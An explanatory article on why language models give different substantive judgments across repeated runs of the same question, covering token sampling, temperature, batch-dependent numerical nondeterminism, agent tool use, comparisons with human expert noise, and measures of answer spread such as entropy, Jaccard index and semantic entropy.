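# Run-to-Run Instability of Open-Ended Judgments in Language Models

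## How a model produces an answer, and why a repeat can differ

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask these models questions that have no answer key, such as how likely a ceasefire is to hold, which of two job offers to take, or whether an essay deserves to pass. If someone asks the same question in two new conversations, the replies may disagree in substance while both sound sure. A run is one complete reply to one prompt, with no memory of earlier replies. Run-to-run instability is a change in the substance of a model's judgment between runs with the same question and information.

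A model can answer the same question differently mainly because of how it writes, but also because of the machines that run it and the material it looks up.

### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on all the text so far, which includes the question, any hidden instructions from the company that runs the service, and whatever part of the reply already exists. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

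The tutorial *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service model with only four possible next tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. A "greedy" decoder takes the most probable token, so it looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about 36 runs in 100 would do something other than look up the order.

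Temperature is the setting that controls how far the decoder strays from the most probable token. It enters the formula as a number T that divides every score before the exponential:

p(token i) = exp(score i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(score j / T)

With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
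| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Engineers seldom want this for ordinary prose because it tends to produce repetitive text. They often prefer to sample after excluding improbable tokens, either by keeping only the k most likely (top-k) or by keeping the smallest group whose probabilities reach a chosen total (top-p).

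The random numbers come from an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal argue that two copies of a model given the same text and seed will compute the same probabilities, draw the same number, and pick the same token, and so begin the next step with identical text again. This also assumes that equal inputs yield exactly equal scores, which often doesn't hold in commercial services.

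### How one fork changes the conclusion

Every sampled token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so sampling can change the verdict as well as the phrasing. An example with invented probabilities shows how.

Suppose someone asks whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, and the reply opens with "The deciding factor is". The next token is "inflation" with probability 0.55 and "unemployment" with probability 0.45. A reply that continues with "inflation" goes on to discuss rising prices and ends in "no" with probability 0.9. A reply that continues with "unemployment" discusses layoffs and ends in "yes" with probability 0.8. Across many runs:

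P(yes) = 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.415

P(no) = 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585

P(two runs disagree) = 2 × 0.415 × 0.585 ≈ 0.49

Nearly half of all pairs of runs contradict each other. Yet most replies give a paragraph of reasons for one side and then a conclusion that was very probable *given that paragraph*, so each looks settled. A reader who sees only one reply cannot tell that a slightly different fifth word would have led to a different conclusion.

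Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 helps little, and two runs still disagree 47 per cent of the time. The probabilities at the fork move only to about 0.60 and 0.40, because they were close to even at the start. The probability of the likelier conclusion on each branch rises much more, to 0.99 for "no" after "inflation" and 0.94 for "yes" after "unemployment". Greedy decoding ends the disagreement because it always takes "inflation" and concludes "no", but it does so by hiding the other branch from the user, without changing the model's probabilities.

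Real replies contain hundreds or thousands of such steps. Many forks are harmless, and different routes often reach the same conclusion. Reasoning models pass through more forks than models that answer at once, because they first write a long passage of working, which the user may never see. An ordinary model applies the same layers of calculation in the same order every time, and different chains of reasoning can come from token sampling over a longer text alone. Hydari and Iqbal warn against picturing a reasoning model as choosing at random among lines of thought.

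### Who can still set the temperature

Experimenters have long set the temperature to zero to eliminate random draws, but this option has largely disappeared for the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so their users cannot set a temperature. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, as does the older GPT-6 Sol, so developers can set a temperature on these models if they turn reasoning off.

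Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k, and some values produce an error. For the previous version, AWS's model card *Claude Fable 5.1* requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset. Google requires developers to remove the same settings from requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores custom values, so a researcher who sends temperature 0 may mistakenly believe that it made the runs greedy.

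This does not affect ordinary users, because ChatGPT and Claude do not show them the temperature control anyway, as Banks (2026) points out in *AI Will Never Give the Same Answer Twice*. Fixing the seed is a weak substitute. In *Content generation parameters*, Google Cloud offers only a "best effort" at repeating a response. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files are free to download) on their own machines can still set both the temperature and the seed. The experiments below all set the temperature to zero in at least some runs, which users of Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra cannot do.

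### Different replies at temperature zero

A thousand repeats of one prompt often don't all produce the same reply, even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The explanation starts with how computers add numbers.

A computer rounds most numbers to a fixed count of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because rounding happens after every addition, the order of the additions matters. In the arithmetic that computers normally use, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding before the subtraction, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Both examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the engineer Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. They also added four small numbers and their negatives, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and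 got 102 different totals.

Each token's score is the result of a very long series of such sums. A change in the last digit usually makes no difference, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, it can swap their order. The two replies then continue from different text.

The calculation that produces a model's scores almost never depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. Horace He and his colleagues ran the same large matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit. Engineers had commonly blamed the GPU for changes in the order of addition between identical requests, because its thousands of small cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, and they thought the sums accumulated in that order.

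The order in which numbers are added depends on how many requests the server is handling. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can carry out a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits single sums into pieces, hands the pieces to different cores and adds up the partial results. The same numbers are then added in a different order. Users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them even though every step follows fixed rules. Servers built on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

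The Thinking Machines experiment shows how large this effect can be. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 and with its reasoning mode off. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. The team got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where they gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have later split into at least 72.

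The team then replaced the three operations in which batch size could affect the order of addition with versions that always add in the same order. For example, the old software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four equal pieces one time and a different number the next. The new software always splits it into pieces of 256 terms, with a shorter one at the end. With these changes, all 1,000 replies were identical.

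That result is strong evidence of the cause, but the deterministic software was slower. On a smaller Qwen model, generating 1,000 replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode, built on this work within the month, for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. People who run their own models can therefore get exact repeatability if they accept slower replies, while customers of a commercial service depend on what the provider chooses to do.

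The experiment does not show whether numerical noise ever changes a conclusion. The model wrote a biographical sketch, which draws no conclusion, and both continuations at token 103 are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

### From different wording to different answers

An earlier experiment bears on this, though its models have long since been replaced. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B. They set the temperature to 0, fixed the seed, and ran every set ten times, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5 to 15 per cent between its best and worst run.

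They also counted how many questions got the same result in all ten runs, first by comparing the full text and then by comparing only the option chosen. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o, with worked examples in the prompt:

| Question set | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (does a path return to its start?) | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
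| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| Geometric shapes | 0.0% | 63.2% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

On the first two sets, the wording varied but the answer hardly changed. On college mathematics, the chosen option changed at least once for half of the questions. GPT-4o scored 88 per cent on the mathematics questions if only one of the ten runs had to be right, and 44 per cent if all ten did. Other models did worse. Mixtral chose the same option every time on only 7 per cent of the mathematics questions.

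Two further findings fit the account of forks and batches. Longer outputs agreed less from run to run, both in their text and in the option chosen, as expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge. And when Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual server speed optimisations, its replies were deterministic. In 2024 they could only guess that these optimisations caused the variation in commercial services, but the Thinking Machines result a year later suggests they were right.

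Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from forecasts or recommendations, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Models that reason at length seem more prone to numerical instability. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version altered greedy replies. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where small rounding differences in the first tokens led to different chains of thought and sometimes changed the accuracy.

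### Agents that search and use tools

An agent is a language model inside a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or a command. Other software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model continues. A fork can therefore change what the model reads as well as what it writes.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that automated tests can mark as solved or unsolved. They placed three open-weight models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two agent programs each, and ran every combination ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same agent.

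A difference of a few points in the total score understates how much the results change between runs, because a problem lost in one run offsets a problem gained in another. In one of the agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of problems on an average run. The researchers estimated that it would solve 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent in all five. By that estimate, it would solve 37.4 per cent of the problems in some of the five attempts but not in others.

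Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler agent program, the standard deviation of the score rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. DeepSWE-preview also solved fewer problems in that program, 20.4 per cent against 31.4 per cent at temperature 1.0. Bjarnason and colleagues measured where pairs of runs first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the same program, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. The first difference typically came within the first 1 per cent of everything the agent wrote and read, so greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the difference but left nearly the whole attempt for its effects to grow.

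Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 illustrate the mechanism. The model had to change Paginator, a component of the web framework Django. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". Both were equally reasonable as statements of intent, but the first run went on to search inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

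An agent that reads the news and writes a forecast goes through the same loop as one that solves software problems, but without the tests that reveal a bad run in software, nothing shows which replies came from a worse series of steps.

Tools also introduce variation from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal list changing databases and web pages, the clock, requests that time out, stored memories from earlier sessions, and model updates that leave the service looking the same. Fixing the random seed does not prevent these changes. Prompts that look identical to the user may also differ, because many services insert the current date into hidden instructions. *Dating the Model* (2026) reports identical outputs across repeated runs when that date was held fixed.

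An agent that searches can therefore give two different answers for quite different reasons. For example, it might give a ceasefire a 60 per cent chance of holding on Monday and 40 per cent on Tuesday. If fighting broke out overnight, the forecast should have changed. If one run happened to search for "ceasefire talks" and the other for "ceasefire violations", the gap began with a single differing token, and the news may have been the same on both days. Only a log of the queries and results can show which of these happened. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording what the tools returned and replaying it in every test run. This removes the effect of changes in the outside world. But if every run receives the same articles, the test can no longer detect the instability that comes from the model's own choice of what to search for, which is part of what users experience.

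## What run-to-run instability is and is not

Run-to-run instability is a change of substance while the question and the information stay the same. Researchers use a very similar definition for people. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen asked how much one person's estimates for a task differ when made at different times, from the same information and under similar conditions. If the person has learned something in between, a changed estimate isn't necessarily a sign of inconsistency.

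Researchers who study language models have no agreed term for run-to-run instability. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research from 2019 to 2025 and found that some papers define "consistency" narrowly, in ways that sometimes contradict each other, and others never define it. Some experimenters repeat the same prompt and compare the outputs, while others reword the prompt. Both methods can reveal run-to-run instability, because rewording the prompt doesn't change the question.

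The term "self-consistency" is especially confusing because it has several meanings. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) notes its use to mean reasoning without contradiction, and Novikova and colleagues note its use to mean giving stable explanations when the input varies slightly. It is also the name of a method that samples several answers and returns the most common one.

### Open-ended judgments and their substance

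An open-ended judgment requires weighing considerations, and no answer key can settle it immediately. For example, choosing the best Australian city for a young family is a matter of judgment, unlike naming the capital. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of medical research, separates predictive judgments, which estimate a true value, from evaluative ones, which have no true value. Events eventually show whether some predictions, such as election forecasts, were right, but they never show whether a doctor was right that one treatment would help a patient more than another, because nobody can observe the same patient under both.

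Language models are also unstable on questions with an answer key, as GPT-4o was on college mathematics in 2024. Anyone with the key can tell which of those runs were wrong, but a person who receives two conflicting recommendations has no key to check them against.

That doesn't make every answer equally good. In *Noise*, a book about unwanted variation in human judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) place matters of judgment between fact and opinion and characterize them by "the expectation of bounded disagreement". Two teachers may reasonably give the same essay a B and a B plus, but if one gives it an A and the other fails it, something is wrong with the grading.

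The substance of a judgment is what a reader would believe or do because of it. "The ceasefire will probably hold" and "I expect the truce to survive" have the same substance, so a change from one to the other doesn't count as instability. Comparing texts word for word would greatly exaggerate instability. In GPT-4o's answers to the navigation questions, for example, the wording often varied but the chosen option almost never did. Early measures of consistency mostly matched words, and Novikova and colleagues describe a later move to measures that compare meaning. A small change in wording can still change the substance of a forecast, as when "probably" becomes "almost certainly".

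### Neighbouring problems

Bias is an error that points the same way each time. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony gives the example of several people who estimate how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. They all guess too low, and their average shortfall is the bias. Their guesses also differ from one another, and that spread is the noise. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he regards judgment as measurement, with the human mind as the instrument, so the theory of measurement error applies to it. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on radiation oncology, gives the formula:

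mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the kitchen will take 6 weeks. A model that answers "4 weeks" in every run has a bias of −2 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers "4 weeks" in half its runs and "8 weeks" in the other half has no bias and a noise of 2, so its mean squared error is also 4. Only the second model is unstable. Repeating the question reveals its instability within minutes, while the first model's error stays hidden until the kitchen is finished. Steady errors are a problem in language models. In experiments described by CUHK Business School, Chen Zhi found that models often amplify human biases as well as reproducing them.

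Drift comes from a change to the model. If an essay passes every time in March and fails every time in June because the company replaced the model in May, each version was stable. A language model that samples its tokens can contradict itself within a minute, without any update. Sibony's remark to McKinsey Quarterly that a machine will "churn out the same judgments so long as the algorithm doesn't change" is therefore true of a fixed scoring formula, but not of such a model.

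Different models can also disagree even when each is stable. One might always recommend the job in Berlin and another the job in Madrid. Someone who asks each model only once cannot tell this kind of disagreement from instability.

Logical incoherence is a clash between answers to different questions. For example, a model might give a party a 70 per cent chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 50 per cent chance of not winning it. The two answers can't both be right, even if the model repeats them in every run. Researchers use such clashes to check forecasts before the outcome is known.

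A proper response to new evidence, such as lowering a ceasefire forecast after a night of fighting, is not instability either. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman uses a fingerprint example to distinguish noise from the effect of new information. An analyst who sees only the print and calls it a match one day and inconclusive another day is noisy. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing about ballistics evidence, Kahneman calls that bias, presumably because the task was to judge the print alone. New information can improve a judgment or contaminate it, but the resulting change is not noise in either case.

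People often want variety. Someone who asks for a bakery name five times hopes for five different names. Sibony defines noise as unwanted variability in professional judgments, and he stresses the word "unwanted". Novikova and colleagues note that less consistent models can be more useful for brainstorming. They add that inconsistent answers may prompt users to check what they read, although this can only help users who see more than one answer.

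### Hard cases

Suppose that two restaurants are equally good, and a model recommends one in the first run and the other in the second. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) offers a useful idea from the study of human raters, which is to separate a rater's errors from the set of answers that the rater would accept. If the model would accept both restaurants in both runs, and names one only because the user wanted one name, its judgment hasn't changed. But if the first reply calls one restaurant clearly better and the second reply says the reverse, the judgment has changed, even though neither choice would spoil the evening. (Whether equal evidence can justify different conclusions is a further question.)

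A forecast that moves from 60 to 64 per cent has changed in substance, but only slightly. A simple count of changed answers would treat it like a move from 10 to 90 per cent, so the size of the change matters more than whether the answer changed. The right scale also depends on the case. Grimstad and Jørgensen measured relative differences, but they also reported the differences in hours, because a large relative difference on a small task may have no practical importance. With probabilities, a small absolute difference can be important. A move from 1 to 5 per cent is also only 4 points, but the forecast probability is five times as high.

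Small shifts matter most when a cutoff lies between the two answers. If an aid agency withdraws its staff whenever the risk of fighting exceeds 62 per cent, forecasts of 60 and 64 lead to opposite decisions. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), a study of machine-written text, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored the same passage 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. With a pass mark of 5, it would have passed and then failed. The researchers therefore kept the scores on a continuous scale and used the median of repeated judgments.

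Two runs that give the same recommendation for opposite reasons are harder to classify. One run might advise a graduate to join a firm because it is about to expand, and another because it will stay small. The recommendation is stable, but the claims about the firm contradict each other. The contradiction may not matter to a graduate who only wants a yes or no, but it matters a great deal to one who hopes for a quick promotion. It is best to score the conclusion and the explanation separately. Novikova and colleagues likewise treat the stability of explanations as its own property, separate from whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

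Two runs of a searching agent may find different web pages and reach different conclusions, each reasonable given the pages behind it. If the same web was open to both runs, the choice of what to read was part of the judgment. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) cites research in which the number of features that an examiner noticed in a print varied from test to retest. The print had not changed, so the examiner had no new evidence. "Same information" should therefore mean the information available to each run, not just what it read. A page counts as new evidence if it appeared online between the two runs, but not if one run simply overlooked it.

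### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman and colleagues study organisations, such as courts and insurers, in which many people judge many cases. They divide the noise in such a system into three kinds, for which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives short definitions. Level noise is a difference in people's average judgments. Pattern noise is a difference in how they respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's responses to the same case. All three have equivalents among language models:

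| Kind of noise | Example among people | Equivalent among models |
|---|---|---|
| Level | One judge gives longer sentences than another on average | One model gives lower marks than another on average |
| Pattern | An oncologist responds unusually to one type of tumour | One model is always harsher than the others on humorous essays |
| Occasion | A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days | One model gives the same essay different marks in two runs |

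Only occasion noise matches run-to-run instability. The other two require at least two judges, and a user who asks one model the same question repeatedly has only one. According to *Precision in the Face of Noise*, occasion noise is a part of pattern noise, and the quantities combine as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

If pattern noise consists of a stable part and an independent occasion part, the squares of those parts also add. Suppose several models mark a set of essays, with a level noise of 2 marks, a stable pattern noise of 2 and an occasion noise of 1. The system noise is the square root of 4 + 4 + 1, which is 3 marks. Removing all the occasion noise would only reduce it to about 2.8. Each model would then give the same essay the same mark every time, but a student's mark would still depend heavily on which model the school used.

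Measuring occasion noise requires the same judge to see the same case twice, which rarely happens in ordinary work. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026) analyses 134,000 reviews from four research funders. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, and little came from some reviewers being stricter overall. The disagreement over particular applications combines pattern noise and occasion noise. To separate them, reviewers would have to score the same application twice without recognising it the second time.

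Repeating a judgment is much easier with language models than with people, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Fatigue and time pressure cause occasion noise in people, while random sampling and server load cause it in models.

### How well experts repeat themselves

Ulery and colleagues retested 72 fingerprint examiners about seven months after a first test. Without being told, each examiner received 25 pairs of prints they had already compared. The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90.1 per cent of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive". In one random sample of 265 correct matches, 20 changed to no conclusion and 9 to the opposite decision.

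Examiners repeated 92 per cent of the matches they had rated as medium or easier, but 69 per cent of those they had rated as difficult. Ulery and colleagues think that much of the variation arises because examiners must put borderline cases into fixed categories. Examiners repeated only 30 per cent of their wrong decisions to rule out a match, so a second look exposed most of these mistakes.

*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports a similar test over a much shorter interval. Pathologists scored 15 tumour samples for the protein PD-L1 on one day and again on the next, which gave 4,441 pairs of scores. Both scores fell on the same side of a 1 per cent cutoff in 95.9 per cent of pairs, and on the same side of a 50 per cent cutoff in 91.4 per cent. The samples and pathologists were the same for both cutoffs, so an expert's apparent stability depends partly on which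 cutoff is used.

Estimates without fixed categories can vary far more. Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced software professionals to estimate, over three months, the hours needed for 60 programming tasks. They hid six repeated tasks among the others. To measure inconsistency, they divided the larger of the two estimates by the smaller and subtracted 1, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differ by 50 per cent. The mean difference was 71 per cent and the median 50 per cent. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7. One professional estimated 8 hours for a task and later 25 hours for the same one. The sample was small, but each of the seven at least doubled or halved an estimate on some task.

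### Are models less noisy than people?

Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* tells businesses that language models show far less noise than people and repeat their decisions "with striking consistency". It summarises *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025), which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two economic games. All three models have since been replaced.

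In the main game, the player sells an item at auction and sets a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which the item will not sell. The game lasts 60 rounds, and the player learns the profit after each one. In the other game, the player decides how many newspapers to order before knowing how many customers will want one. For each model, the researchers created 40 players with the age, gender and field of study of real people, and compared them with human players from earlier experiments.

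Feng and colleagues ran every version of the experiment three times. These repeats are the part of the study that measures run-to-run instability, and they showed almost none. The sequences of prices, orders and profits correlated above 0.99 between repeats, and changing the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference. It would be unfair to judge the software professionals' correlation of 0.7 against this result, because a player can calculate the best strategy in both games, but nobody can calculate the right number of hours for a vaguely described programming task. Correlation also doesn't detect every change, since it would still be 1 if every price in the second run were exactly 5 higher than in the first.

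The paper's comparison with people measures a different kind of variation. Across all players and rounds, the standard deviation of the reserve price was 23.3 for people, 11.7 for GPT-4o, 8.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures include differences between players and sensible reactions to the number of bidders. For example, GPT-4o's average reserve price was about 2 with one bidder and more than 20 with many. A group of 40 people is also bound to vary more than 40 copies of one model with different biographies, so the figures are weak evidence about whether one person is noisier than one model. The models also differed from each other, with average reserve prices of 23.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 18.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16.1 for GPT-4o, although each model closely repeated its own results.

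The paper does not support Nanyang Technological University's further claim that models over-react to subtle changes that people barely notice. Feng and colleagues changed the models' behaviour with explicit instructions to seek or avoid risk, and with records of human play to imitate, neither of which is subtle. When the number of bidders rose from four to ten, people raised their average price to nearly 40, while the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26.

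## How to measure the spread of open-ended answers

No single measure of spread suits all open-ended answers, because they take different forms. A forecast is a number, a verdict is a choice, a set of recommendations is a list, and advice is often a page of prose.

### Numbers and choices

The usual measure for numbers is the standard deviation. For n runs with answers x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, it is:

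s = √[ sum of (xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Suppose four runs put the chance that a ceasefire will hold at 60, 64, 56 and 60 per cent. The average is 60 and the squared differences from it add up to 32, so the sample standard deviation is the square root of 32/3, or about 3.3 percentage points.

Percentage points understate changes near 0 and 100 per cent, so one can convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before taking the standard deviation. A move from 1 to 5 per cent is then a change of 1.65, about ten times as large as a move from 50 to 54 per cent. This method fails if any run produces an answer of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because the log-odds are infinite.

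For choices, the simplest measure is the agreement share, the fraction of runs that give the most common answer. The flip rate is the fraction of cases whose answer changes between two runs. For a single question with many runs, it is the fraction of all pairs of runs that disagree. Entropy, which comes from information theory, also takes account of how many different answers there are. If p is the fraction of runs that gave a particular answer:

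H = − sum over all answers of p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 when every run agrees and 1 bit when two answers split the runs evenly. Here are four possible results of asking ten times for the best Australian city for a young family:

| Answers in ten runs | Agreement share | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adelaide 7, Perth 3 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Adelaide 7, Perth 1, Hobart 1, Cairns 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 1.36 |
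| Adelaide 5, Perth 5 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

If seven of ten runs produce Adelaide, the agreement share is the same whether the other three all give Perth or are scattered across different cities. An even split between Adelaide and Perth has a higher flip rate than the scattered result but a lower entropy, so which model looks less stable can depend on the measure. The flip rate is the easiest to interpret because it estimates the chance that a user who asks twice will get two different answers.

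These three measures treat all disagreements as equally large. If the options have a natural order, such as "reject", "revise" and "accept", numbering them and taking the standard deviation is better. For a single claim in a longer reply, the counterpart of the agreement share is intrinsic confidence, the degree to which fresh runs agree with the claim or at least do not contradict it.

### Lists

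The Jaccard index measures how much two lists overlap. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two runs each recommend five restaurants and have three in common, the two lists contain seven different restaurants, so the index is 3/7, or about 0.43. With more than two runs, one can average the index over all pairs.

The Jaccard index ignores order. If both runs rank the same n items, Spearman's rank correlation compares the orders, where d is the difference between an item's two positions:

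ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when two runs rank items in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If two runs rank the same five restaurants and differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 0.9. It is also 0.9 if they differ only in the order of the bottom two. For a user who wants one restaurant and so cares only about the top, the flip rate of the first item is more informative.

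*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses five studies of the brands that language models recommend. Some studies measured how many brands an answer named, and others measured how similar the texts were or how far a few brands dominated. Żatuchin treats these measures as complementary. When Gemini answered questions about Valentine's gifts, for example, the number of brands per answer had a standard deviation of 2.1 to 3.7 across repeats, but that number could stay at twelve while every brand changed. Żatuchin's own research group carried out all five studies, and his company sells a product that uses the method. The second version of the paper withdraws several results that came from synthetic data.

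### Free text

The best-known measure for free text is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They wanted to catch false answers that a model makes up arbitrarily, and they tested the method on models that are now obsolete, such as Llama 2. The method samples several replies to the same question, and another language model checks whether the replies in each pair imply each other. Replies that do, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", go into one group. The method then calculates the entropy of the groups instead of the exact texts. The groups can be weighted by the model's probabilities if the service reveals them, or otherwise by their share of the replies.

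Suppose a model gives ten replies about a job offer in Berlin: six recommend it, three advise against it and one declines to choose. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits, however much the wording varies.

Later critics objected that the groups ignore degrees of similarity. Forecasts of 60 and 61 per cent fall into different groups, just as forecasts of 60 and 10 per cent do. Nikitin and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), therefore replaced the groups with degrees of similarity. Small samples also tend to make the entropy estimate too low, because they may miss rare answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that a model that makes the same mistake every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

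Two long replies almost never imply each other completely, because each contains details that the other lacks. A strict test of mutual implication would therefore put every reply in its own group and give the maximum entropy, even if all of them recommended the same job. It is better to extract the conclusion from each reply and then group the conclusions.

Grouping answers by keyword takes less computation. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked models for uses of a plastic bottle. They used a list of 105 keywords to sort more than half a million ideas into themes such as gardening and survival, and calculated the entropy of the themes. This works for uses of a bottle, but it would group "take the Berlin job" with "don't take the Berlin job" because both contain the same keywords.

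### The question, the wording and the run

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Because the variances of independent causes add up, as in the formula for system noise, it is possible to work out how much each contributes. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, starts from this formula:

total variance = variance of the average results of different questions + average variance between runs on the same question

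Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, calls the part that comes from the choice of questions data noise and the part that comes from repeated runs prediction noise. The same formula can separate the effect of wording from the effect of repetition. Suppose a researcher words the ceasefire question in three ways that mean the same thing and runs each version four times:

| Wording | Forecasts (%) | Average | Standard deviation |
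|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 64, 56, 60 | 60 | 3.3 |
| B | 70, 74, 66, 70 | 70 | 3.3 |
| C | 50, 54, 46, 50 | 50 | 3.3 |

The variance within each wording is 32/3, or 10.67. The variance of the three averages is (0² + 10² + 10²)/2 = 100, for a standard deviation of 10 points. But because each average covers four runs, that variance includes a quarter of the run variance, or 2.67. Subtracting this leaves 97.33, so the standard deviation between wordings is about 9.9 points.

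The total variance is 97.33 + 10.67 = 108, of which wording accounts for 90 per cent and differences between runs for 10 per cent. A researcher who ran only wording A, even a thousand times, would report a spread of 3.3 points and miss that wording B gives 70 per cent.

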